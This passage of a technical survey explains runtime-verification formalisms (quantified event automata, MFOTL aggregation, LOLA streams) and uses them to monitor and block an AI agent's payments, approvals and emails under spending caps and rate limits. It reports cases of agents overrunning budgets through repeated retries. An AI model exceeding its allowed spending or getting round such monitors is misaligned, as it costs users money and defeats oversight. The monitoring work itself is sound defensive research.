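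For the payment rule, C+ has to treat payments as creation events, as well as confirmations. If only confirmations were creation events, event 3 of the running trace would have no automaton, since nobody confirmed ACME with 80, and the payment would pass.

Shen and colleagues also examined 240 of the violations by hand. They classified 121 as real bugs and 103 as false alarms, and could not settle the other 16. The false alarms came from rules that were too strict, legitimate uses the rules didn't allow for, and events the monitor missed.

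PyMOP can also work offline, storing the slices and checking them afterwards. On 68 of the projects with the highest overheads, this took 95 times as long as the tests alone, compared with 11 times for D. However, stored traces make violations easier to investigate and show which checks are redundant. *Faster Explicit-Trace Monitoring-Oriented Programming for Runtime Verification of Software* (Guan, d'Amorim and Legunsen, 2025) uses them when developers rerun tests after changing a program. If all the traces for a rule within one method were identical in the old version, the tool generates and checks only one of them in the new version, which makes it up to 3.9 times faster.

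## Quantified event automata and rules that mix every with some

Plain slicing fixes every argument within a slice, so its automata cannot check that a payment is at most the amount the user confirmed. With a quantified event automaton (QEA), the rule's author chooses which arguments to fix, and the automaton stores the others. The author also chooses, for each fixed argument, whether the rule must hold for every value or for at least one. *Quantified Event Automata* (Barringer, Falcone and colleagues, 2012) introduced the formalism as a generalization of slicing.

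### Quantified and free variables

A QEA consists of a list of quantified variables and an event automaton. Each variable in the list has "for every" or "for some" in front of it, and can have a condition such as $x \neq y$. The event automaton is a finite-state machine whose transitions name events with values or variables as arguments. A transition can also have a guard, which is a condition for taking it, and an assignment, which changes stored values. Variables that aren't in the list are free, which means they get new values as events arrive, and each slice has its own copy of them.

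Take the rule that no payment may exceed the amount the user last confirmed for that recipient. The list is "for every $x$", and *limit* and $a$ are free:

| State | Event | Guard | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| unconfirmed | confirm($x$, limit) | | confirmed |
| unconfirmed | pay($x$, $a$) | | breach |
| confirmed | confirm($x$, limit) | | confirmed |
| confirmed | pay($x$, $a$) | $a \le$ limit | confirmed |
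| confirmed | pay($x$, $a$) | $a >$ limit | breach |

In the running trace, ACME's slice has a confirmation of 120 followed by payments of 80, 120 and 120. The confirmation sets *limit* to 120, so all three payments pass. A payment of 130 would break the rule.

The same event name can also appear with different variables. Suppose several agents share a file and only one may edit it at a time. On start($x$), the automaton stores $x$ as the agent that is editing, and start($y$) with $y \neq x$ is a breach until stop($x$) occurs. Plain slicing can't express this because it must get a single binding from each event, so it allows only one list of variables per event name.

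### From slices to one verdict

A trace passes or fails as a whole, so the quantifier list has to combine the verdicts of the slices. Let $\theta$ be the binding chosen so far, $\Lambda$ the rest of the list, and $D_x(\tau)$ the domain of $x$ in the trace $\tau$. Barringer and colleagues define acceptance from left to right:

- $\tau$ passes "for every $x$, $\Lambda$" under $\theta$ if it passes $\Lambda$ under $\theta[x \mapsto d]$ for every $d \in D_x(\tau)$.
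- $\tau$ passes "for some $x$, $\Lambda$" under $\theta$ if it passes $\Lambda$ under $\theta[x \mapsto d]$ for at least one $d \in D_x(\tau)$.
- When the list is empty, $\tau$ passes if the automaton accepts the slice for $\theta$.

The domain of $x$ contains the values that $x$ takes when events in the trace match events in the automaton. In the running trace, the recipients are ACME and Bolt. In first-order temporal logic, the domain also includes values that have not appeared in any event.

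This difference can weaken a rule. Suppose a rule says that every reviewer on a team must approve a document. A reviewer who has done nothing yet is not in the domain, so the rule passes without their approval. To include everyone, the software can log an event reviewer($r$) for each team member at the start, and the automaton has to include that event.

### A withdrawal limit

In *MARQ*, Reger, Cuenca Cruz and Rydeheard present a tool for monitoring QEAs. One of their examples is the rule that no user may withdraw more than 10,000 dollars within 28 days. A free variable $s$ can hold the running total, but a 28-day period can begin at any withdrawal, so the monitor may have to track several totals at once.

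One solution quantifies over both the user $u$ and the starting time $t$, which gives each period its own slice. Another quantifies only over the user and makes the automaton nondeterministic, so that it can follow several runs through the same slice:

- In the state "ready", a withdrawal leaves one run in "ready" and starts another in "counting", with $t$ set to the time and $s$ to the amount.
- In "counting", a withdrawal at time $t_2$ adds its amount $a$ to $s$ if $t_2 - t \le 28$ and $s + a \le 10{,}000$.
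- If $t_2 - t \le 28$ but $s + a > 10{,}000$, the run moves to "exceeded".
- If more than 28 days have passed, the monitor drops the run.

The quantifier list is "not for some $u$", so the trace passes if no user has a run in "exceeded". For one user's withdrawals, the totals are:

| Withdrawal | Period from day 1 | Period from day 20 | Period from day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 on day 1 | 6,000 | | |
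| 3,000 on day 20 | 9,000 | 3,000 | |
| 5,000 on day 30 | dropped | 8,000 | 5,000 |
| 2,500 on day 40 | | 10,500, exceeded | 7,500 |

The published automaton starts counting only when a withdrawal is 10,000 or less, and it has no transition for a larger one, so it misses a single withdrawal of 12,000. Adding a transition from "ready" straight to "exceeded" for amounts above 10,000 fixes this.

On a log of 150,000 events, the version with one quantified variable took 2.1 seconds and the version with two took 3.1 seconds. The same limit takes only a short formula in MonPoly, because its language has a SUM operator.

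### Which reviewer approved which version

Suppose an agent edits documents and people review them. Two possible rules sound much alike:

- **Single-reviewer rule:** for every document, some reviewer approved all its versions.
- **Any-reviewer rule:** for every version of every document, some reviewer approved it.

This trace separates them:

1. version(Plan, 1)
2. approve(Ana, Plan, 1)
3. version(Plan, 2)
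4. approve(Ben, Plan, 2)

Both rules can use the same automaton. For a document $d$, reviewer $r$ and version $v$, it starts in "no version", moves to "waiting" at version($d$, $v$), and moves to "approved" at approve($r$, $d$, $v$). Every state except "waiting" is accepting. After event 4, the slices for the plan are in these states:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | approved | waiting |
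| Ben | waiting | approved |

The any-reviewer rule has the list "for every $d$, for every $v$, for some $r$". It requires at least one "approved" in each column, and each column has one, so the trace passes. The single-reviewer rule has the list "for every $d$, for some $r$, for every $v$". It requires a row without "waiting", and there is none, so the trace fails. If Ana also approves version 2, both rules hold.

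The "No version" state has to be accepting because the quantifiers combine each document with the version numbers of all the other documents. If a budget has only one version, its slice for version 2 is empty and shouldn't count against it.

Plain slicing with "for every" in front of all three variables can't express either rule. If Ana approves both versions and Ben approves only the second, both rules hold, so the automaton has to accept every slice, including "version, approve" and the bare "version" for Ben and version 1. If instead Ana approves version 1 and nobody approves version 2, both rules fail, but every slice is still one of these two sequences, so the automaton accepts them all.

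The any-reviewer rule can avoid this. It doesn't matter who approved a version, so the log can leave the reviewer out, or a QEA can get the same result by making $r$ free. Reger and colleagues treat a "for some" at the end of the quantifier list this way, which cut the time on one test with 200,000 events from 355 to 37 milliseconds. The single-reviewer rule needs its quantifier because the same person has to approve the different versions.

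### When "some" belongs inside the rule

All of a QEA's quantifiers come before the automaton, so whatever value "for some" picks has to work for the whole trace. Some rules need a fresh choice each time. Suppose a company wants at least one support mailbox $x$ in which, after every complaint, some employee $y$ replies before the next complaint arrives:

$$\text{for some } x,\ \text{always}\big(\text{complaint}(x) \rightarrow \text{next}((\text{not complaint}(x)) \text{ until for some } y,\ \text{reply}(x,y))\big)$$

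The following trace satisfies the rule:

1. complaint(Billing)
2. reply(Billing, Ana)
3. complaint(Billing)
4. reply(Billing, Ben)

Ana is the witness for the first complaint (the value of $y$ that makes "for some $y$" true), and Ben is the witness for the second. If we move "for some $y$" to the front, a single employee has to reply to both complaints in time, and neither Ana nor Ben did. Replacing "for some $y$" with "for every $y$" would require both of them to reply to each complaint.

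This depends on the deadline. If a reply could come any time after a complaint, Ben's reply would count for both complaints, since it comes after both. On a finite trace, whoever replies after the last complaint has also replied after all the earlier ones. Moving the quantifier to the front therefore makes no difference with a plain "eventually".

For the rule with the deadline, the QEA can quantify only over $x$ and leave $y$ as a free variable. A complaint opens a case, a reply from any $y$ closes it, and a second complaint while the case is open is a failure. The automaton can discard the value of $y$ immediately because nothing later depends on it.

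Suppose that several employees can take on a complaint before the next one arrives, and at least one of them must eventually resolve it. In the formula, we replace reply($x$, $y$) with "take($x$, $y$) and eventually resolve($x$, $y$)". Many complaints can be unresolved at once, each with its own group of employees. The automaton would have to store all the groups, and a fixed number of free variables with one value each can't hold them. The quantifier list can't distinguish the complaints either, because they all carry the same value, Billing. First-order temporal logic can state the rule because $y$ can take a new value at each complaint.

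A QEA can still express such a rule in two ways. The definition allows any function as an assignment, so one free variable could hold an entire table of complaints and employees, but then ordinary code replaces the quantifier. Numbering the complaints is cleaner. With complaint($n$, $x$), the quantifier list becomes "for some $x$, for every $n$, for some $y$", and each complaint can have its own witness. The version of the withdrawal rule that quantifies over starting times uses the same idea.

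### Blocking a call when a witness may still appear

When the agent saves a third version of the plan, both reviewer rules fail until somebody approves it. If the monitor blocked every call that made a rule fail, it would block the save, and reviewers would never get a version to approve.

Barringer and colleagues use four verdicts: strong failure, weak failure, weak success and strong success. No continuation of the trace can change a strong verdict, but a weak one may still change. If all quantifiers are "for every", one slice that can no longer reach an accepting state gives a strong failure. If all are "for some", one slice that can no longer leave the accepting states gives a strong success. If the list mixes the two, their method reports only weak verdicts. This is correct for the single-reviewer rule, because an approval can turn failure into success and a new version can turn success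 back into failure.

The method is too cautious for other mixed lists. Suppose a rule with the list "for every $d$, for some $r$" requires some reviewer to approve each document before the agent publishes it. If the agent proposes publish(Plan) and nobody has approved the plan, publishing it would break the rule permanently, because any later approval would come too late. The method still reports only a weak failure. If we make $r$ free, the same rewriting that made monitoring faster, only "for every $d$" remains and the verdict becomes a strong failure, so the monitor can enforce the rule by blocking the call.

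The single-reviewer rule doesn't allow this rewriting, but we can ask about its condition at the moment of publication:

$$\text{publish}(d) \rightarrow \text{for some } r,\ \text{for every } v:\ \big(\text{once version}(d,v) \rightarrow \text{once approve}(r,d,v)\big)$$

If the agent proposes publish(Plan) after event 4, Ana's approval of version 2 and Ben's of version 1 are missing. A reviewer who hasn't appeared yet has approved nothing, so the monitor can safely block the call. Once Ana approves version 2, a new attempt passes. A third version doesn't affect that verdict, only the next publication, which may have a different reviewer as its witness. In general, the monitor can decide a mixed rule before a call if the rule asks only about the call and what came before it. (To evaluate this one with finite tables, the violation form has to take $r$ from earlier approvals of $d$.)

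A rule that requires a future witness needs an event after which no witness can appear. Reger (2017), in *A Story of Parametric Trace Slicing, Garbage and Static Analysis*, proposes such events for Java programs. If a program must close every file it opens, failure to close a file becomes final when the program can no longer reach that file. An extra event at that point moves the automaton to a failure state. For an agent, archiving a document could be such an event if reviewers can't approve archived documents. The monitor could then block an archive call while approvals are missing. Reger notes that free variables make final failures harder to recognize, because a path to an accepting state counts only if its guards can be true.

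### MarQ and the translation to rule systems

MarQ, the tool by Reger and colleagues, won both tracks it entered at the first international runtime verification competition, one for recorded logs and one for running Java programs. In the Java track it scored 396.51 against JavaMOP's 396.45, which its developers regard as a tie. On recorded logs, the comparison with MonPoly depended on the rule:

| Rule | Events | MarQ | MonPoly |
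|---|---|---|---|
| withdrawal limit | 315,000 | 2.57 s | 1.53 s |
| life cycle of a resource | 10 million | 2.04 s | 3,405 s |

The life-cycle rule includes obligations with no deadline, so MonPoly had to use a very large time limit instead.

MarQ's running time depends heavily on the number of quantified variables because, as in plain slicing, each variable multiplies the number of possible bindings. With 100 documents, 10 reviewers and 20 version numbers, the reviewer rules have up to 20,000 bindings. For a rule with one quantified variable and a million events, an index reduced the time from 96 seconds to 0.2 seconds.

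Kassem, Falcone and Lafourcade used MarQ to check the logs of electronic exams. The tool's age may be a problem for an agent project. Rule authors have to build each automaton in Java code, and the tool directory entry *QEA* (gitmoss.fyi, 2025) lists the software as unmaintained since 2019.

Another option is to turn the automaton into a rule system, which keeps a set of facts and updates it at each event. For the original payment rule, two rules are enough:

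- At confirm($x$, $y$), add the fact Confirmed($x$, $y$).
- At pay($x$, $y$), if there is no fact Confirmed($x$, $y$), add the fact Fail.

Reger and Rydeheard (2018), in *From Parametric Trace Slicing to Rule Systems*, developed an automatic translation from QEAs to rule systems and implemented it in Scala. The translated rules can be slower than handwritten ones because they also record incomplete bindings, which slicing handles in the background. In an extended version with the same title, Reger and Rydeheard (2021) measured this on a rule about Java iterators. For 113,333 events, the handwritten rules took 56 seconds and the translated ones took 175, which fell to 53 after an optimization removed redundant states.

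Rule systems can express some rules that slicing can't. For example, checking the order in which a program acquires locks requires following chains of any length. But the translation covers only QEAs whose quantifiers are all "for every". Reger and Rydeheard don't yet know how to translate "for some" in general, though they think few rules need it rather than a free variable. One of their examples requires every voter to belong to some party and rank all its candidates, which has the same quantifier pattern as the single-reviewer rule. An earlier handwritten rule system for this example records all the facts and computes the verdict only at an event that marks the end of the trace.

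## Sums and counts for spending caps and rate limits

Many rules for agents limit a total, such as the money spent in a day or the number of emails sent in an hour. A quantified event automaton can keep a total in a free variable, although the withdrawal limit needed several runs at once to cover overlapping periods. *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2015) instead extends MFOTL with operators that compute totals from tables. The extension was first published in 2013 and is modeled on the database language SQL.

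### Grouping and summing

Their main example is a fraud rule: no user may withdraw more than 10,000 dollars within 31 days.

$$\text{always, for every } u, s:\; [\text{SUM}_a\ a.\ \text{once}_{[0,31)}\ \text{withdraw}(u,a)](s;u) \rightarrow s \le 10{,}000$$

The monitor evaluates the formula from the inside out. The "once" part gives a table of users and amounts from the last 31 days. The $u$ after the semicolon is the grouping variable, so the monitor splits this table by user. It then adds up the amounts $a$ in each group and calls the result $s$. The $a$ before the dot marks a variable that the aggregation removes, so the resulting table has the columns $s$ and $u$. The rest of the formula can use this table like any other. The operators CNT (count), MIN, MAX and AVG (average) work the same way.

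If $W$ is a table of the last 31 days' withdrawals, this SQL query finds the users who break the rule:

`SELECT u, SUM(a) AS s FROM W GROUP BY u HAVING SUM(a) > 10000`

The query is short because it leaves out the step that builds $W$. SQL has no temporal operators, so checking the rule at every point of a log requires storing positions and timestamps as extra columns and comparing them with arithmetic.

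### Why Bob's withdrawals add up to 12

Basin and colleagues use a small log to show a flaw in the formula above. Bob withdraws 9 and 3 at time 5 and another 3 at time 8, for a total of 15, but the formula gives 12.

The error is in the table for "once withdraw($u$, $a$)", before SUM is applied. That table is a set of rows, so it can contain (Bob, 3) only once, and the second withdrawal of 3 adds nothing. SUM correctly adds one value from every row, because it works on a multiset, a collection that can contain the same value several times. SQL keeps duplicate rows unless a query specifies DISTINCT, so the SQL query would give 15.

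Letting the logic keep duplicates would cause other problems. Suppose a row satisfies $A$ twice and $B$ three times. It could then satisfy "$A$ or $B$" three times or five times, and either choice breaks some standard law of logic. The right count for "not $A$" is even less clear.

The repair is to make the rows different. Let the predicate ts($t$) be true when $t$ is the timestamp of the current position, and sum over "once (withdraw($u$, $a$) and ts($t$))":

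| Formula under SUM | Bob's rows after time 8 | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| once withdraw($u$, $a$) | (9), (3) | 12 |
| once (withdraw($u$, $a$) and ts($t$)) | (9, time 5), (3, time 5), (3, time 8) | 15 |

Two positions can have the same timestamp, so the number of the position is a safer choice. MonPoly has a built-in predicate `tp(i)` for it, so the part under SUM becomes

`ONCE[0,30] (withdraw(u,a) AND tp(i))`

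In the sample log supplied with Basin and colleagues' guide to MonPoly, Alice withdraws 6,000 on day 10 and 6,000 on day 30, and MonPoly reports her with a total of 12,000. Without `tp(i)`, the two equal amounts would merge, her total would be 6,000, and MonPoly would report nothing. `tp(i)` has to be inside `ONCE` so that `i` is the position of the withdrawal. Outside `ONCE`, `i` would be the current position for every row, and equal amounts would still merge.

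Position numbers still fail if two equal payments occur at the same position, because the log's table for that position is also a set. This can happen when a model proposes two identical calls in one step and the software logs them together. A unique number in the event itself, as in pay($n$, $x$, $a$), also handles this case. Merging then becomes useful, because if the software accidentally records payment 17 twice, the identical rows count once.

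### Groups without rows

The sum and the count of an empty multiset are 0, and its average is undefined. With a grouping variable, however, an empty group has no row, so a user who has withdrawn nothing is missing from the table rather than listed with a total of 0.

This matters for a rule left over from the discussion of single-use confirmations, that two identical confirmations should allow two identical payments. We can count the confirmations and the payments of each pair and require that there are never more payments than confirmations. After event 5 of the running trace, the counts are:

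| Pair | Confirmations | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| (ACME, 120) | 1 | 2 |
| (Bolt, 80) | 1 | no row |
| (ACME, 80) | no row | 1 |

The monitor compares the counts by joining the two tables, and only (ACME, 120) is in both. It therefore reports the duplicate payment at event 5 but misses the unconfirmed payment of 80 to ACME. The rule needs a second part that forbids any payment whose payee and amount have no matching confirmation.

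SQL has a related problem, because a sum over no rows is NULL and a comparison with NULL is never true. A program that blocks a payment if "spent today plus this amount is greater than the cap" would let the first payment of the day through, whatever its size, unless it converts NULL to 0 before adding.

### A daily cap for an agent

Suppose an agent may spend at most 500 euros a day. With numbered payments and a window of 24 hours, the rule is

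$$[\text{SUM}_a\ n,x,a.\ \text{once}_{[0,24h)}\ \text{pay}(n,x,a)](s) \rightarrow s \le 500$$

There is no grouping variable because the cap covers all recipients together. The window starts at 0, so the sum includes the proposed call. If the sum covered only earlier payments, an agent that had spent 499 euros could still pay 5,000. We could instead add the new amount to the earlier total, but with a cap per recipient, the monitor would never check the first payment to a recipient, because there is no row with an earlier total to join it with.

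Here too, the software must remove blocked calls from the trace. Otherwise a rejected payment of 5,000 euros would keep the total above the cap for the next 24 hours, and the agent couldn't pay anyone.

"A day" can also mean a calendar day. The two readings disagree on this trace:

1. Monday 23:00, pay(1, ACME, 400)
2. Tuesday 01:00, pay(2, Bolt, 400)

Under a calendar cap both payments pass, because each day has a total of 400. Under the 24-hour cap the second payment brings the total to 800, and the monitor blocks it. MFOTL's time windows always count back from the current event, so a calendar cap needs an extra event, newday, which the software logs at midnight in an agreed time zone:

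$$[\text{SUM}_a\ n,x,a.\ (\text{not newday}) \text{ since pay}(n,x,a)](s) \rightarrow s \le 500$$

The sliding cap is stricter. Payments on the same calendar day are less than 24 hours apart, so a trace that obeys the sliding cap also obeys the calendar cap, except on the 25-hour day when the clocks go back. A calendar cap is easier for a user to check against a bank statement, but it lets the agent spend 1,000 euros within a few minutes around midnight.

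Next, the author has to decide which payments count. Counting every attempt and counting only successes have the same drawbacks as they did for single-use confirmations. A good compromise is to count a payment from the moment the monitor allows it and to stop counting it if it fails. For that, we replace "once pay($n$, $x$, $a$)" with

$$(\text{not failed}(n)) \text{ since}_{[0,24h)}\ \text{pay}(n,x,a)$$

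A payment whose result never arrives stays in the total as a precaution, because the money may have left the account despite the timeout.

Refunds can also let an agent exceed its spending cap. If the agent pays 400 euros on Monday and gets them back on Tuesday, and the software logs the refund as a payment of −400, a cap of 500 euros per calendar day lets the agent spend 900 euros on Tuesday. Removing the original payment from the sum, as for a failed payment, avoids this. But an agent that keeps buying and returning things could then move any amount of money in a day. If the cap is meant to limit the total the agent pays out, and not only the net amount after refunds, refunds shouldn't restore the allowance.

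If the agent pays in several currencies, grouping by currency gives it a separate allowance of 500 in each. To enforce a single cap across all currencies, the software should convert each amount when it records the payment. It should also keep the original amount, because the payment rule still needs it. If the software converted old payments at the current rate, the total could rise above the cap without any new payment.

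Calls proposed in the same step need an order. Suppose the cap is 500 euros, nothing has been spent yet, and the model proposes three payments of 200 in one step. If the monitor adds each payment separately to the total from before the step, all three pass and the agent spends 600. If the software adds them to the trace one at a time, the first two pass and the monitor blocks the third. If it logs all three at one position, the monitor can detect the breach, but the formula doesn't determine which payment to drop.

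The cap itself may also change during a run. One of the rules by Basin and colleagues compares each user's withdrawals with the limit that the user set last, which is the $\ell$ that satisfies

$$(\text{not for some } k,\ \text{limit}(u,k)) \text{ since limit}(u,\ell)$$

The log needs a default limit at the start. Without one, the table of limits is empty, so the monitor has nothing to compare the total with and allows everything. If a user lowers the limit below what the agent has already spent, that change violates the rule immediately, even though there is no call to block. A rule for agents should therefore apply only when the agent makes a payment.

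### Rate limits

Suppose an agent may send at most two emails in any six hours, so that three emails within six hours are a breach. Someone without a counting operator might nest two windows:

$$\text{email and once}_{(0,6h)}\big(\text{email and once}_{(0,6h)}\ \text{email}\big)$$

(The round bracket before the 0 excludes the current moment, so that an email can't count as its own predecessor.) If the agent sends emails at 09:00, 14:30 and 20:00, the outer "once" at 20:00 matches the 14:30 email, and the inner one looks back from 14:30 and matches the 09:00 email. The formula reports a breach, although the three emails span 11 hours. Because the second window starts at the email matched in the first, the three can span almost 12 hours and still trigger a report.

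This error only causes false alarms in a limit, but it is more dangerous in a requirement. For example, if a deletion needs three approvals within six hours, the nested formula accepts approvals spread over more than six hours.

With numbered emails, we can put the windows side by side and measure both from the current email:

$$\text{email}(n_1) \text{ and once}_{[0,6h)}\ \text{email}(n_2) \text{ and once}_{[0,6h)}\ \text{email}(n_3)$$

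together with the condition that the three numbers differ. This is correct, but a limit of 100 emails would need 101 variables and 5,050 inequalities. With a count, only the constant changes:

$$[\text{CNT}_n\ n.\ \text{once}_{[0,6h)}\ \text{email}(n)](c) \rightarrow c \le 2$$

At 20:00 the window contains the emails from 14:30 and 20:00, so the count is 2 and the email passes.

CNT counts rows, so the author has to know what a row stands for. If the log has one row email($n$, $x$) per recipient, an email to three people counts as three. To count emails, we hide the recipient $x$ and then apply CNT to "for some $x$, email($n$, $x$)". To count different recipients, we hide the email number $n$ instead, with "for some $n$, email($n$, $x$)". Merging equal rows, which caused the error with Bob, gives the right answer here.

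### Updating a window

A monitor can keep a running total for each group, adding new amounts and subtracting expired ones, which is faster than summing the whole window again at every event. Basin and colleagues do this when an aggregation applies directly to a "once" formula. They also store how many copies of each row are in the window, because a row leaves the table only when its last copy expires.

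When a payment leaves the window, the monitor can update sums and counts by subtraction, and averages from those two, but it can't update MIN or MAX this way. Suppose the window contains payments of 40, 90 and 60, in that order. When the 90 expires, the maximum becomes 60, so the monitor must have stored the 60 as well as the 90. It can discard the 40 once the 90 arrives, because the 90 is larger and stays in the window longer. In general, for MAX, the monitor only has to keep amounts that no later amount equals or exceeds.

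Tangwongsan, Hirzel and Schneider (2020), in *In-Order Sliding-Window Aggregation in Worst-Case Constant Time*, solve the problem for any associative operator, meaning one whose result doesn't depend on how the steps are grouped. Their algorithm, DABA, takes constant time even in the worst case. MonPoly uses an older algorithm that applies the operator as few times as possible. Heimes, Traytel and Schneider (2025) proved that algorithm correct in Isabelle, in *Formalization of an Algorithm for Greedily Computing Associative Aggregations on Sliding Windows*. MonPoly's operator is the union of tables, which has the same difficulty as MAX because when an old table expires, its rows may still be in newer ones.

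VeriMon at first did not support aggregation. In *A Formally Verified, Optimized Monitor for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic*, Basin, Dardinier and colleagues added aggregation and a faster way to update windows, and proved the extended monitor correct. Comparing its output with MonPoly's exposed previously unknown bugs in MonPoly.

### MonPoly, PostgreSQL and STREAM

The 2015 study compared MonPoly with the database PostgreSQL and with STREAM, a system that runs SQL-like queries on streams of events. The logs were artificial, with 500 users who each made five withdrawals a day on average (100 users for the rule about peaks). For logs of 2,000 days, the running times in seconds were:

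| Rule | STREAM | MonPoly | PostgreSQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most $10,000 in 31 days | 14 | 48 | 1,650 |
| The same, only while a flag is on | 28 | 50 | over 3,600 |
| The same, with a limit set by the user | error | 101 | over 3,600 |
| Largest withdrawal in a week at most twice the 91-day average | error | 110 | 3,458 |
| On average at most 150 withdrawals per user in 31 days | 19 | 48 | 1,650 |
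| At most five peaks (twice the average or more) in 31 days | 59 | 395 | 2,099 |

MonPoly took about a hundredth of a millisecond per withdrawal to check the plain cap. It used less than 50 MB of memory on every rule, regardless of the log's length. STREAM was faster on the four rules it could finish. STREAM has windows but no "since" operator, so for the second rule Basin and colleagues had to count how often each user had turned the flag on and off. For the third rule they had to treat time as ordinary data, and STREAM ran out of memory. On the fourth rule, STREAM crashed on MAX.

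PostgreSQL's running time grew much faster than the log. For the plain cap, five times as much data took about 22 times as long (76 seconds for 400 days, 1,650 seconds for 2,000 days). But PostgreSQL was checking the rule at every position of a finished log with a single query. An agent's payment software only has to add up the last 24 hours when a new payment arrives, and a database with an index on the time column can do that quickly. The results therefore don't count against keeping a simple cap in a database. MonPoly's advantage is in rules that combine a total with other temporal conditions. Stream languages, which define the running total by an equation, are another option.

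### Budgets in agent systems

*APEX* keeps its cap in a database. For each payment, it adds up the current day's settled payments, including those whose access tokens the agent has already used. It refuses the payment if this total plus the new amount exceeds the daily budget. In the tests, the budget was $100 and each request cost $10, so the first ten requests succeeded in each normal run of 20. Over all test scenarios, the policy reduced spending from $550 to $400. The tests used simulated payments and a single server with a local database, so they did not cover payments that compete across several servers.

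In the Agent Identity Protocol, agents carry signed tokens and pass on more restricted ones when they delegate a task. Each token contains a spending ceiling in whole cents, and a delegated token's ceiling can't be higher than that of the token it came from (Prakash 2026, *AIP*). The token doesn't record what the agent has spent. An agent with a ceiling of 500 cents could give six others 100 cents each, and every token would be valid even though the six ceilings add up to 600. Prakash leaves tracking the total to the software that runs the agents, and a rule with SUM would fit there.

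Missing or late checks have cost users money. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents overran their budgets, mostly through fees for language-model calls. One user reported about $2,150 in unintended spending, and another lost $235 in four days. In the wider collection of 110 reports, the most common pattern was agents repeatedly retrying a failing step. Khan found the cases in public bug reports, largely by searching for words such as "budget" and "runaway", so they show that the problem recurs across many projects, but not how common it is.

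Khan also tested when the check should happen, running an agent in a retry loop with a two-cent budget 30 times under each of six control mechanisms. Three mechanisms limited the number of steps and ignored the cost, and two tracked the cost but checked it only after each call. All five exceeded the budget in every run. The sixth, Khan's own library, estimates the cost of a call in advance and refuses the call if the estimate doesn't fit the budget. It never exceeded the budget. The library is written in Rust and has elaborate protections against misuse, but for a single agent a four-line Python counter with the same estimates did equally well, so checking before the call made the difference.

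With several agents, an early check is not enough. In another experiment three agents shared a budget of 60 units (a unit is a thousandth of a cent). Each call cost 23 units, and the estimate was 31:

| Method | Budget | Calls allowed | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| check first, record the cost after the call | 60 | 3 | 69 |
| check and reserve in one locked step | 60 | 1 | 23 |
| split the budget equally in advance | 60 | 0 | 0 |
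| split the budget equally in advance | 100 | 3 | 69 |

With the first method, all three agents checked the budget before any had recorded a cost. This happened in all 30 trials, but the setup was almost deterministic, so the repetitions add little evidence. The lock prevents this because each agent reserves its 31 units before the next one checks, and the software returns the unused part after the call. Splitting the budget needs no lock, but a share of 20 units is too small for any call. Khan's library makes the first method impossible to write by accident because a Rust program that uses the same budget value in two places doesn't compile.

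Reserving in advance also ties up money. The library's standard estimates averaged 6.2 times the actual cost, with a median of 2.5 times. For reasoning models, the estimates aren't reliable upper bounds, because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the limit on output length doesn't cover. Khan recommends the provider's own controls as the main protection for these models. A payment tool avoids most of this difficulty because a call like pay(17, ACME, 120) contains the amount, so the monitor can reserve exactly 120 before the tool runs.

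## Stream languages for quantitative rules

MFOTL computes a spending total by putting the day's payments into a table and adding up a column. Most programmers would instead keep a running total in a variable and add each payment to it. Stream runtime verification uses specification languages based on this approach. A rule is a list of equations that compute output streams (sequences of values) from input streams. *LOLA* (D'Angelo, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2005) introduced the first such language and tested it on a memory controller and the PCI bus, which connects the parts of a computer.

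### A daily total in LOLA

A LOLA equation can use constants, ordinary operations such as + and "or", if-then-else, and offsets. The offset `s[-1,0]` is the value of `s` one position earlier, or 0 if there is no earlier position. A trigger is a true-or-false stream that raises an alarm wherever it is true.

The recursive definition of "since" is already a LOLA equation, `since = B or (A and since[-1,false])`. LOLA allows the same kind of recursion with numbers. For a cap of 500 euros per calendar day, let the inputs be the amount of each payment and the number of the day:

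```
newday = (day != day[-1,0])
total  = (if newday then 0 else total[-1,0]) + amount
trigger total > 500
```

On five payments, this gives the columns `total` and "Alarm" (the last column belongs to a second version):

| Payment | Day | Amount | `total` | Alarm | `spent` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday | 200 | 200 | | 200 |
| 2 | Monday | 250 | 450 | | 450 |
| 3 | Monday | 100 | 550 | yes | 450 |
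| 4 | Monday | 40 | 590 | yes | 490 |
| 5 | Tuesday | 400 | 400 | | 400 |

Payment 4 would fit under the cap if the monitor had blocked payment 3, but `total` still includes the blocked amount. With MFOTL, the software had to remove blocked calls from the trace. Here the equations can do it themselves:

```
proposed = (if newday then 0 else spent[-1,0]) + amount
allowed  = (proposed <= 500)
spent    = if allowed then proposed else proposed - amount
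trigger not allowed
```

Now only payment 3 raises an alarm. Whether a payment counts depends on whether earlier ones counted, and a plain MFOTL formula can't refer to its own earlier value.

The order of resetting and adding matters. A similar sum in *Decentralized Stream Runtime Verification for Timed Asynchronous Networks* (2023) returns 0 at the position of the reset. If we copied it for the cap and reset the sum at the day's first payment, the rule would allow a first payment of 5,000 euros because the sum at that position would be 0.

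MFOTL merged Bob's two equal withdrawals into one, but a stream is a sequence, so it keeps repeated values and the sum includes both.

### Checking the equations and their memory in advance

Some equations don't define a unique stream. `s = not s` has no solution, and `s = s and (amount <= 10)` can have several. To exclude such cases, LOLA builds a graph of which stream uses which, with the offset on each link, and rejects the program if the offsets around any closed path add up to zero. In the second version of the cap, `spent` uses `proposed` at the same position, and `proposed` uses `spent` one position back. The offsets around that loop add up to −1, so LOLA accepts the program. Without the `[-1,0]`, they would add up to zero and LOLA would reject it.

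The same graph shows how much the monitor must store. For equations that only look back, the monitor keeps each stream's values only as far back as the largest offset. The cap needs the previous `day` and the previous `spent`, so the monitor stores two numbers regardless of how many payments there are. *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) multiplies the offset by the size of a value to get a bound in bytes.

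The bound limits the number of values stored but not their size, so it is consistent with the pigeonhole argument that the payment rule needs memory that grows. D’Angelo and colleagues show that a single unbounded integer can serve as a stack of bits, where doubling the integer and adding a bit pushes that bit, and halving the integer pops it. Memory stays within a fixed number of bytes only if the values have a fixed size.

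### Sliding windows and events at arbitrary times

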